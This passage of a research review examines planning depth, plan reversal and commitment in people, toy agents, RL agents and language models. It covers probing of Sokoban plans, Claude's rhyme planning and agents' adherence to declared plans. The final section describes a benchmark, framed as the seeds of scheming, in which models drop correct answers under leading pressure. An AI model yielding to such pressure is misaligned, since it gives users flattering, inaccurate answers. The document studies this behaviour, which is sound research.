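If the firm uses these numbers at step 1, the rule helps it at depth 2 and hurts it at depth 3. In both cases the firm does not look again. At depth 2 it therefore never sees the bonus, so it delivers and gets 3 instead of −5. At depth 3 it never sees the penalty, so it expands the job and gets −5 instead of 3. Looking again would have gained the depth-3 firm 8, and even a 0.2 chance of gaining 8 is worth 1.6, far more than the cost of looking. But the firm had to estimate the gain before looking, and nothing in its old window suggested that the gain could be so large.

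An agent could use experience to estimate how likely reconsidering is to lead to a change. If one in five of its past reconsiderations did, 0.2 is a reasonable estimate. However, an agent that stops reconsidering also stops collecting evidence, so it may never correct an estimate that is too low. It also needs to track how its reversals turned out, which may differ from how they looked at the time. At depth 2, switching to the bonus looks like a gain of 2 but is actually a loss of 8. If an agent's reversals have done as much harm as good, it should not spend any time or computation on reconsidering.

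Because the cost of thinking affects both foresight and reconsideration, lowering it can make an agent worse off before making it better off. If the cost of looking again falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected gain of 0.4 exceeds it, so the depth-2 firm looks again, discovers the bonus and ends with −5. If the cost falls far enough for the firm to look three steps ahead and still reconsider, it gets 3 again. Reversals are most likely at intermediate costs, which are low enough for an agent to look again but too high for it to see everything the first time.

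### Stubborn goals

People hold on to goals more firmly than a simple comparison of rewards would justify. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews the evidence and argues that this is often useful. In one experiment it cites, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others afterwards. Those who learned them afterwards tended to stay with their choice, although they had invested nothing in it.

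Holton and colleagues give several reasons why such persistence might help. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore other recipes and concentrate on finding the ingredients. She is also less likely to notice the takeaway on her way home. A goal can also motivate people when the benefits behind it are too distant or abstract to guide each action. For example, footballers who came for the exercise find themselves trying to win.

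In one family of models, named after Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, people stop considering other goals once they have chosen one. These models don't explain how people ever give up a bad choice. Holton and colleagues propose that people monitor the current goal and consider others again only when it falls below some threshold, such as an expected rate of progress. In a study by Holton and others, participants worked towards a chosen goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value.

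Monitoring takes less computation than a full search because the agent follows one route instead of all of them. It would also work well for the firm. Suppose that at step 1 the firm extends only its own plan by a step, and searches for alternatives only if the plan has become worse. At depth 2, delivery is still worth 3, so the firm delivers and gets 3. At depth 3, the value of expanding has dropped from 5 to −5, so the firm searches, finds that it should deliver, and again gets 3.

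The hiker would do worse, finishing with 10 points instead of 14. At the lake, her shore path is still as pleasant as she expected, and the main road after it adds 1 point. Her plan has not lost any value, so she does not look at the ridge. She would find the gorge only if her threshold were strict enough for a dull last leg to count as a disappointment.

### Following a plan until it runs out

An agent can also keep its intentions by carrying out several steps before it plans again, as the agents in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* do. Each time the agent plans, it draws a random limit on how many states it may examine, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. It searches towards its goal, guided by a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and settles on a route to a promising state.

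Because the agent replans only when its current route runs out or it meets an unexpected state, it ignores anything else it would have seen as its planning window moved forward. This rules out exactly the changes of plan that count as reversals here. The agent would also miss any news that does not show up as an unexpected state.

Under this rule, the agent whose prize grows by 1 point per step no longer delays forever. It carries out its whole plan and collects 2 points at time 1 with a depth of 2, or 10 points at time 9 with a depth of 10. The firm gets the same results from carrying out its whole plan as from resoluteness, 3 at depth 2 and −5 at depth 3.

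Sometimes an agent keeps to a plan because it has destroyed the alternatives. In one puzzle, an agent has to collect a gem from a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent ignores the doors when it estimates distance, so it may use its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then find a second locked door behind the first. It could have reached the gem if it had collected two more keys first. An irreversible move keeps a choice in force whether the choice is good or bad. Odysseus benefited from one when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Expanding the job was also irreversible for the firm, but it did harm.

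People seem to expect others to plan in this piecemeal way. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, showed viewers 16 animations of the gem puzzle and analysed 18 people's answers about which gem the agent wanted. In one animation, the agent wasted a key on the way to the red gem. As soon as it opened the door, viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem, although it could no longer reach that gem. A standard model, in which agents plan perfectly but occasionally slip, instead shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

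Across all 16 animations, participants' average answers correlated at 0.87 with the predictions of a model that combined partial plans with random slips. Models with slips alone did slightly better when the agent had only taken a few false steps, but much worse when its plan was at fault. Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations to contain particular mistakes, so the experiment shows how people interpret short-sighted behaviour but doesn't measure how often they behave that way themselves.

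### Money already spent

Sunk-cost bias is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) combines it with present bias. In its model, agents who give up feel an extra loss equal to some fraction of what they have already put in.

In one example, an agent counts immediate costs double and feels half of any wasted spending as an extra loss. A yoga class takes 10 points of effort and brings a benefit of 19. A basic membership costs 1 in advance and 2 on the day, while a deluxe membership costs 4 in advance and nothing more. An unbiased agent would buy the basic membership, which is cheaper, and gain 6. A naive agent also buys it, but on the day the remaining cost of 12 feels like 24, so it stays at home and loses 1.

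A sophisticated agent buys the deluxe membership. On the day, the effort feels like 20, which is 1 more than the benefit, but wasting the membership would feel like a loss of 2, so the agent goes to the class and gains 5. If it had only present bias, it would know that it wouldn't go, so it would buy neither membership.

Sunk-cost bias does not always help a sophisticated agent. In another example, a course has three projects to finish in four weeks, and doing two in one week takes more effort than doing them separately. A naive student leaves two projects until the last week and finishes only because she is reluctant to waste her earlier work. She gains 3.5, whereas with present bias alone she would have given up and lost 4. A sophisticated student with both biases foresees the rush at the end and never takes the course, although she could have gained 5.5 by spreading out the work.

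Sunk costs don't easily hold the firm to its plan, because they tie an agent to a project more than to a particular plan. The firm's preparation is useful whether it delivers or expands, so neither choice wastes it. Suppose instead that the firm had to buy materials at step 0 that only delivery could use. At depth 2, expanding looks 2 points better than delivering, so the firm would deliver only if wasting the materials felt like a loss of more than 2. But if the materials cost 2 or more, delivering would earn no more than skipping, and the firm would have no reason to start. The bias can therefore hold the firm to its plan only if each wasted point feels like a loss of more than one.

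### Distrust of later selves

An agent that expects to break its plans may settle for less than it could achieve. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post from the MATS research programme, treats an agent at different times as a series of players who share the same long-term reward. Each player makes the best choice it can, given its beliefs about what later players will do. The post shows that the result can be poor even when all these beliefs are correct and the agent discounts the future in a way that does not itself cause it to abandon plans.

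Suppose an agent can collect 0, 1 or 2 points each day, and each day's points count 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. It takes 1 as long as it has always taken 1, but if it ever takes anything else, it will take 0 every day after that. On any given day, taking 2 would therefore be worth 2 in total, while continuing to take 1 is worth 10. So the agent keeps taking 1, although taking 2 every day would be worth 20.

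The threat is the weak point, because if the agent did take 2 one day, it would have no good reason to punish itself the next. The post acknowledges that such a threat may not be credible. Its everyday example is more plausible. Dean wants to work hard and would work better after an early night, but he doesn't believe he will make use of the rest. So he stays up late working, and the next day he is in the same position again.

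The post conjectures that a shared identity can replace these predictions. For example, a recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, without calculating how one drink would affect her later choices. An identity can also preserve a bad pattern. Charlie, another character in the post, sees herself as hard-working and would feel guilty about going to bed early after a slow day, so she stays up and has another slow day.

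The sophisticated firm with a depth of 2 can fall into a similar trap. It skips every job because it expects to expand any job it prepares. If its terminal values later improved enough for it to deliver, a firm that relied on its old record would keep skipping and never find out. It could test its belief by preparing one more job. Expanding again would leave it 6 points worse off than skipping, but if it delivered, it would gain 2 points on that job and could expect to gain 2 on every similar job afterwards.

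## Trained systems without an explicit planner

Suppose earlier walkers have put a signpost at every junction showing, for each path, the most enjoyment anyone has had between there and the village. The sign in the car park shows 14 for the lake and 10 for the wood, so the hiker heads for the lake. The sign there shows 11 for the ridge and 7 for the shore path, so she takes the ridge. She finishes with 14 points, the highest total of any route on the map, without tracing any routes herself.

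Many trained AI systems have no explicit planner, a component that generates possible action sequences and compares their predicted results. Instead, training adjusts a neural network until it turns a description of the situation straight into an action, or into a score for each available action. Such a system can act with more foresight than a program that searches several steps ahead, or with much less.

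### Foresight stored in learned values

An action value is the total reward an agent will collect if it takes an action and then continues as well as it can. An agent with accurate action values only has to look one step ahead and pick the available action with the highest value. This gives it the best possible total, just as exact terminal values do for a one-step planner.

The firm with the job to prepare could learn its action values in rounds, starting with all of them at zero. In each round, it sets the value of an action to that action's reward plus the highest value, from the previous round, among the actions available next.

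| Round | Skip | Prepare | Deliver | Expand | From the bonus on | What the firm then does | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Skips | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −5 | Prepares, then expands | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | Prepares, then delivers | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 | Prepares, then delivers | 3 |

The final totals match those of planners that look 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps ahead with a terminal value of zero. Each training round carries the effect of a reward one step further back, so after four rounds the values include everything a four-step search would find. The firm looked ahead during training, and afterwards it only compares two numbers at a time.

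Inaccurate values make the firm short-sighted. After two rounds of training, its value for expanding the job includes the bonus but not yet the penalty, so it prepares and then expands, as it would with a planning depth of 2. One more round corrects this if the firm has a record of the penalty. If its records always stopped at the bonus, the value of expanding would stay at 5 however long training went on.

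Models often learn foresight incompletely from training. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe, using the best moves found by searching every possible game to its end. The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions, compared with at most 8 per cent for untrained models using the same answer format. But on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board, they chose matching moves only about 57 per cent of the time, whereas a full search would give all those versions the same values.

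Stored foresight can also go out of date. If the client drops the penalty, a firm that plans four steps ahead from the contract will expand its next job and gain 5. A firm that relies on its old values will keep delivering for 3 until something makes it try expanding again. A network that takes the contract as part of its input might adjust at once, but only if its training prepared it for contracts without a penalty.

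### What an early intention could be

After four rounds, the firm values preparing at 3, which assumes that it will deliver. But the firm has no plan to deliver, only a policy that it will apply at step 1. If the policy stays the same, so does its choice for step 1, and there is no earlier intention for it to overturn.

The firm with only two rounds of learning has contradictory values from the start. Its value of 3 for preparing is still based on delivering afterward, although it already values expanding at 5. Someone who worked out the plan behind the 3 would wrongly think that the firm changed its mind at step 1.

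A trained system can still have something closer to an early intention. One candidate is an internal plan, a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to later actions and helps cause them. Researchers can sometimes decode such a pattern. Further computation can reverse the plan by changing the pattern before the system acts, without new information from outside.

A language model can also state a plan in words and later reverse it by doing something else, while the original plan stays in the text. But the written plan may never have guided the model's choices, in which case departing from it changes nothing inside the model.

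A prediction of what a system will do is not an intention. Anyone who knows the firm's finished values can predict at step 0 that it will deliver. A classifier that reads a network's internal activity may predict equally well just by detecting circumstances in which the network usually acts a certain way. If the network then does something else, the prediction was wrong, but the network has not reversed a commitment.

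To tell a plan from a prediction, researchers have to alter the internal pattern and check whether the later action changes. Decoding it is not enough, because networks contain information that they don't act on. In Nagar and Tan's experiment, classifiers at every layer of the network perfectly separated legal boards from boards that no game could produce, but the models still responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves.

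### As-if depth

As-if depth is the planning depth that best fits a system's behaviour. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated it for people playing four-in-a-row by fitting a search program to their moves. An as-if depth can help predict what a system will do even if nothing inside the system corresponds to a search.

The same behaviour often fits several planning depths. After four rounds of learning, the firm acts like a planner with a depth of 3, 4 or 100 and a terminal value of zero, but also like one with a depth of 1 and exact terminal values. From this behaviour, an observer can rule out some combinations of depth and terminal value, but needs other evidence to choose among the rest.

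Depth is also hard to separate from reward. Suppose an observer sees a firm prepare a job and then expand it. The firm may have a depth of 2 and not have seen the penalty. Or it may have foreseen everything, but somebody else will pay nine-tenths of the penalty, so expanding is worth 4 to it and delivering only 3. From this one job, the observer cannot tell whether the firm reversed an intention to deliver or intended to expand all along.

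In a different job, where the penalty came at the same time as the bonus, the short-sighted firm would see both at step 1 and deliver, while the other firm would still expand.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in recorded human behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind someone's choices. Because different combinations of rewards and planning methods can produce the same choices, it has to assume something about how the person plans. Most methods assume unlimited foresight. Kim and colleagues instead assume that a person's underlying rewards stay the same across choices, but that people look further ahead in some situations than in others.

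The method trains a separate policy for each of several depths. Each policy learns from the sum of rewards over its own number of steps, plus a learned estimate of all later rewards. Another network weights the policies in each situation so that the mixture matches what people did.

The researchers tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched the person's action in episodes not used for training.

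| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no rewards or depths | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing the depth to vary improved the predictions, but a network that simply copied people's actions predicted them better, so a good fit is weak evidence that people planned to the inferred depths. The method's policies also don't search when they act. Their "depth" is how far ahead training counted rewards explicitly before relying on a learned estimate, so they rely on foresight stored during training.

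The inferred depths also need careful interpretation. Near other vehicles, the method gave more weight to shallow policies for people crossing the road and to deep ones for drivers. The size of the shift for drivers was only weakly consistent across training runs. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by changing how far ahead people can look, for example with time pressure.

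### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can look inside an artificial network as well as observe its behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable.

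The agent is model-free, so it has no built-in component for simulating the results of its moves. Its network has three layers and runs three times before every move, carrying its internal state from one run to the next. It learned from 250 million steps of play. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. An agent can meet these conditions without an explicit planner.

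The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity, to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board layout. When drawn on the board, their predictions mostly formed connected routes that led boxes to targets.

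Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never steps here" to the agent's internal activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In other levels, they redirected a box the same way. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

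| Attempted change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, patterns from the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, patterns from the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 levels, made from 25 originals by rotation and reflection. Some random patterns worked much better than others, but on average the patterns from the probes did better than the random ones at every layer. The agent evidently uses the patterns from the probes to choose its moves, so they are plans and not merely clues to what it will do.

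The plans also improve when the agent has longer to compute. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra runs per episode. The probes became better at predicting its later moves over those steps. In some examples, the decoded plan first sent a box along an obvious route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. During training, these patterns developed along with the agent's ability to solve extra levels after a pause.

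A switch of this kind resembles a reversal, because the agent had all the relevant information from the start, but no planning window has moved forward. The agent stays where it is and keeps examining possible plans until it finds a problem with the one it favoured. If it had to act before it finished, its first step might suit a plan it was about to drop.

The interventions are strong evidence that plans influence the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates those plans is weaker, because it depends mainly on examples in which the agent replaced a poor plan with a better one. However, the agent also formed plans in unfamiliar levels, including some in which walls appeared and disappeared. An agent that only remembered good moves would probably struggle in such levels.

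The network's structure suits Sokoban unusually well because each position in its internal grid corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any kind of environment. The experiment shows that training can produce internal planning, but not that larger or more capable systems also plan internally.

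### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models produce text one fragment, or token, at a time. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether they plan, because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced internal mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found that it can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line.

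TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one of the researchers' examples, in which the model completed a rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active at the start of the line. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with a particular concept. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model ended the line with "jaguar" instead. When they left it active and suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit".

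These interventions serve the same purpose as the ones in Sokoban. They show that the choice of ending depends on the features and that the model had another rhyme available. Planning to end on "rabbit" is a fairly clear early intention, since the model chose the word before writing the ones that lead up to it. If the model had dropped "rabbit" halfway through the line without interference, that might have been a reversal, but here the researchers caused the change.

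The plan covers only one line, and selecting a target word in advance takes less foresight than comparing the consequences of several action sequences. The example also doesn't show how often the model plans this way. A stronger model might plan whole verses or arguments, but researchers would need to test that separately.

### Deep search with little effect on the move

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. When they play a game, this text often looks like a search through candidate moves, replies and further moves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this search determines which moves the models choose.

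Chen and colleagues held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, on a board the same size as in the human experiments. Fourteen of the models provided their full written reasoning, across a total of 9,696 turns. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. They checked 140 of these trees against trees a person had made by hand, and the maximum depth agreed in 98.6 per cent of cases.

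Each model looked an average of between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and the mean across models was 1.8. This is less than the 4 to 6 moves estimated for people, though those estimates are probably too high. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the analysis accounted for this, models that searched deeper did no better.

Chen and colleagues then compared several rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. A deep rule scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best replies. A shallow rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move. The shallow rule predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough usable data. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, it was the shallow rule 1,236 times and the deep rule 512 times. The researchers also tried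 a rule with an adjustable weight for deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every model.

They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and asked them to choose again. When they removed the final decision and everything about the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32, 39 and 60 per cent of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the models changed it in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of turns. Also putting back the paragraphs that looked further ahead lowered these figures by at most 2.1 percentage points.

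The deeper paragraphs therefore added little to the shallow ones. However, a shallow paragraph may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking deeper elsewhere, and deleting the deeper text afterwards would not remove its influence on that verdict.

The shallow rule also has some foresight built in. It scores a position by counting features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces, and a row of three matters because one more move could complete it. Models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats than to their own won more games. A player who recognises threats can often block them without searching further. The as-if depth of one means that these models gain little from their written search, but they may still take later moves into account.

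Ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions of the board could become less reliable with every imagined move, so that relying on distant positions would do more harm than good. Alternatively, the networks may be poor at combining information spread across a long text. Either way, a model's written plan to play a certain square two turns later is a weak early intention, because it has little effect even on the move the model is choosing now.

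The results cover one game and models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played, but they return only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues could not analyse how they searched. Stronger models may make better use of deep search, and the same experiment could test this if researchers had access to the full text of their reasoning.

### How much a model plans without writing

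A model's written reasoning could also follow a plan that already exists inside the network. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the experiment's tasks. The 12 tasks included mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. At each point in a model's reasoning, they used probes to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

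In one task, the models went through a list one digit at a time to decide whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times. Until the models reached the last digit, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Once the models had counted that digit, the probability rose to 97 per cent for the smaller model and 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

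For questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes often detected some sign of the answer near the start. But these early signs were generally less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when made to respond without written reasoning. They therefore seem more like a rough first guess than a finished solution that the model then writes out.

The probes also showed limited foresight about the text itself. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. Predictions reached further ahead in tasks with a regular pattern, such as counting digits. Early predictions of the reasoning's total length were unreliable for most tasks. They worked well for counting, but there the length depends on the length of the list, which is available to the model from the start.

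The counting result shows that neither model computed the answer internally before starting to count. But a model can plan to count every digit without having computed the result, just as the hiker can plan to walk to the village without knowing when she will arrive. A probe can also fail because the information is in a form it cannot decode. And a model could choose the last word of a line while leaving most of the earlier words undecided, so poor foresight about the next few tokens is compatible with the rhyming result.

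*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many planning steps a model can complete without writing any of them down. The model is given a map in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. It sees all the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the way there. The start of each branch gives no clue, so the model has to follow the connections between the centre and the target in a single run of the network.

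| Model | Preparation for the task | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Extra training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions and examples | 7 steps |

These figures are generous, because a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing on any of the map widths tested. Larger models were much better at maps with many branches, but gained only a few steps of depth. The models failed on a map with just 13 points when its two branches were six steps long, so the size of the map doesn't explain the small gain in depth.

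The models seem to be limited largely by their ability to discover the method. Those trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, while those that learned on shorter problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps. Models taught to write out the path from the target back to the centre solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. In earlier work, even small networks trained on a mix of short and long problems learned to complete at least 15 steps without writing them out.

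Training on problems of increasing length might therefore get stronger models well past seven steps. OpenAI does not offer public training access to GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only test it with prompts, and they turned off its hidden reasoning. They treat the result as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn, although they doubt that the limit will suddenly disappear in the best models.

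This depth limit also differs from a moving planning window, because the model's input includes the whole map and the goal. The model can follow only a limited chain of connections in one forward pass, but if it can write, it gets another pass for every token and can build on the steps it has already written. A model limited to seven steps without writing may therefore still produce much longer written plans.

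### Task length and planning depth

The research organisation METR publishes a widely cited measure called a "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with planning depth. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing.

A task can be long without requiring much foresight. Checking a thousand invoices against a list may take a person all day, but each check is simple and the next step is always obvious. A chess puzzle may take only a minute but require looking seven moves ahead. A longer time horizon therefore does not by itself show that a model is planning further ahead. The model could have improved by making fewer mistakes, noticing the ones it makes, or learning better action values, without looking any further ahead.

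## Whether language-model agents keep their plans

Researchers have recorded many cases of language-model agents departing from their plans, but their experiments seldom identify the cause. For example, an agent might plan to search the desk and then the shelf, but go to the bed instead. It may have looked one step further ahead and found a better route. It may also have learned something from opening the desk, misread the room, or lost track of its plan.

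### Plans written before acting

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan and then act with that plan in their instructions. The models alternated between reasoning and taking a single action (known as ReAct), and nothing forced them to follow the plan. They attempted 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web, and 204 from WebArena. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds.

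An automatic checker compared each plan with the actions that followed. A plan counted as kept if all its checkable steps appeared in the planned order, however many other actions came between them.

| Runs that kept the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4% | 44.6% | 25.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 28.2% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

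The headline range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's result on SWE-bench.

Models kept long plans less often. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept 49.6 per cent of its plans with four or five steps, 4.8 per cent of those with six or seven, and none of those with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent with a 15 per cent chance of missing each step will complete 44 per cent of five-step plans and 20 per cent of ten-step plans, however far ahead it looks. But if Gemma had missed steps at a constant rate, it would have kept about a third of its plans with six or seven steps, so something else must have contributed.

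The checker counts an unfinished plan as a broken one, so some agents that appear to have departed from their plans may still have been following them when they ran out of moves. In another condition, a program made the models follow a plan that they could not revise, and they still completed every step within their allowance of moves in only 54 to 73 per cent of ALFWorld tasks.

The measurement is also rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with the checker was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, which suggests that it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan even with the full record.

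These results show that a written plan only weakly constrains what these models do. They don't test bounded foresight, because the agents learn new facts as they act. An agent in ALFWorld, for example, finds out what is in a drawer by opening it, and may then have good reason to skip the next two steps of its plan.

Requiring the models to follow a fixed plan helped in some cases. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded in 48.0 per cent of tasks when it could depart from its plan and 55.6 per cent when it had to follow it. Gemma improved from 15.3 to 51.5 per cent. On WebArena, however, DeepSeek fell from 47.2 to 37.2 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the models could also choose other kinds of plan when plans weren't enforced.

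Misreading the situation is another possible cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied pairs of models in which a planner sets a sub-goal and an actor carries it out. They tested the pairs on Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks. In 85.0 per cent of failed attempts, the planner and actor disagreed at least once about the current state of the board, such as which column a box was in. The actor failed to pursue its sub-goal in only 31.1 per cent of them.

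The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because disagreements were common. When GPT-5.6-sol acted as both planner and actor and worked from screenshots, the two roles disagreed at 41.6 per cent of handovers. At that rate, five independent handovers would include at least one disagreement 93 per cent of the time, whether or not it did any harm. An intervention by Li and colleagues provides better evidence. When they gave a GPT-5.6-sol planner and a GPT-5.6-terra actor the correct facts about the board, disagreements fell from 61.9 to 7.3 per cent of handovers and success rose from 47.2 to 84.1 per cent. The models had misread the current position, which looking further ahead would not have corrected.

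### Plans that settle as the model writes

A model can also change its plan without outside input. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of randomly chosen adults in the UK, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers. At each comma, the researchers used the model's internal activity to predict the number that would appear eight tokens later, the third number ahead. Here, the early plan is the information about that number in the model's activity, and a departure is a number that this method predicts wrongly.

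The models' internal activity predicted their later output better as the sequences grew. By the later numbers, it accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's output eight tokens ahead and almost all of the variation in Qwen's. A fixed-length moving horizon doesn't explain this improvement, because a model with such a horizon would look equally far ahead throughout the sequence.

Yan and colleagues attribute the early instability to the change in context. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from text the model would produce, so many continuations are plausible at first. As the model's own numbers fill the context, its predictions become more certain and its plan stops shifting.

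To test this idea, researchers showed the models 64 numbers from a bell curve and asked them to continue. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when Llama continued from 64 numbers of its own. When the true mean was −10, the first new number averaged about −14 in both cases. Qwen had smaller errors to begin with and changed less when it continued from its own numbers.

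The height experiment has a more basic problem as a test of planning. The prompt asked for independent random guesses, so a model that followed it perfectly would not have planned its third number in advance. The models also had to choose the most likely token every time, which can produce a repeating pattern that is easy to predict whether or not the model plans. Each regression used thousands of internal values to fit only 69 sequences, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, although the method penalises complicated fits. No guess was rewarded more than another, so looking further ahead could not have revealed a better choice.

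In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the model gpt-oss-20b to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target on a 9-by-9 grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose a direction. They defined the commitment point as the earliest moment after which the forced choice stayed the same until the reasoning ended.

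The forced choice changed six times on average before that point, which in the median case came about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also announced its choice in words, the forced choice had nearly always settled beforehand, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A researcher who waited for the announcement would therefore miss most of the changes, but the first forced choice comes too early to be treated as a plan.

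These changes all occur within a single decision, before the agent moves, much as the Sokoban agent improved its internal plan while standing still. The model might look further ahead as it reasons, but the experiment does not measure how far. At each step the model sees only the current grid, with no record of its previous moves or thoughts, so it has no plan from the last step to keep or abandon.

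Better knowledge of the position also did not reliably explain the changes. The model's reported beliefs became more certain near the commitment point, but individual shifts in belief did not consistently match shifts in the preferred action. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way.

### Acting against an earlier judgement

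Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) proposes a benchmark for it in language models, with 132 questions on facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. A model first answers a question plainly. It then answers three other versions: one that is reworded, one that follows about 250 tokens of filler, and one that pushes it towards a wrong answer. The push may be a claim that many people say otherwise, a tempting multiple-choice option or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

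The early commitment here is the correct answer to the plain question, and a departure is a wrong answer to a later version. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini remained correct in at least 98 per cent of cases after rewording or filler. Under pressure, Llama remained correct in 83 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the sampling method, and the other two models remained correct in 94 to 97 per cent. Yang describes the benchmark as preliminary and already too easy.

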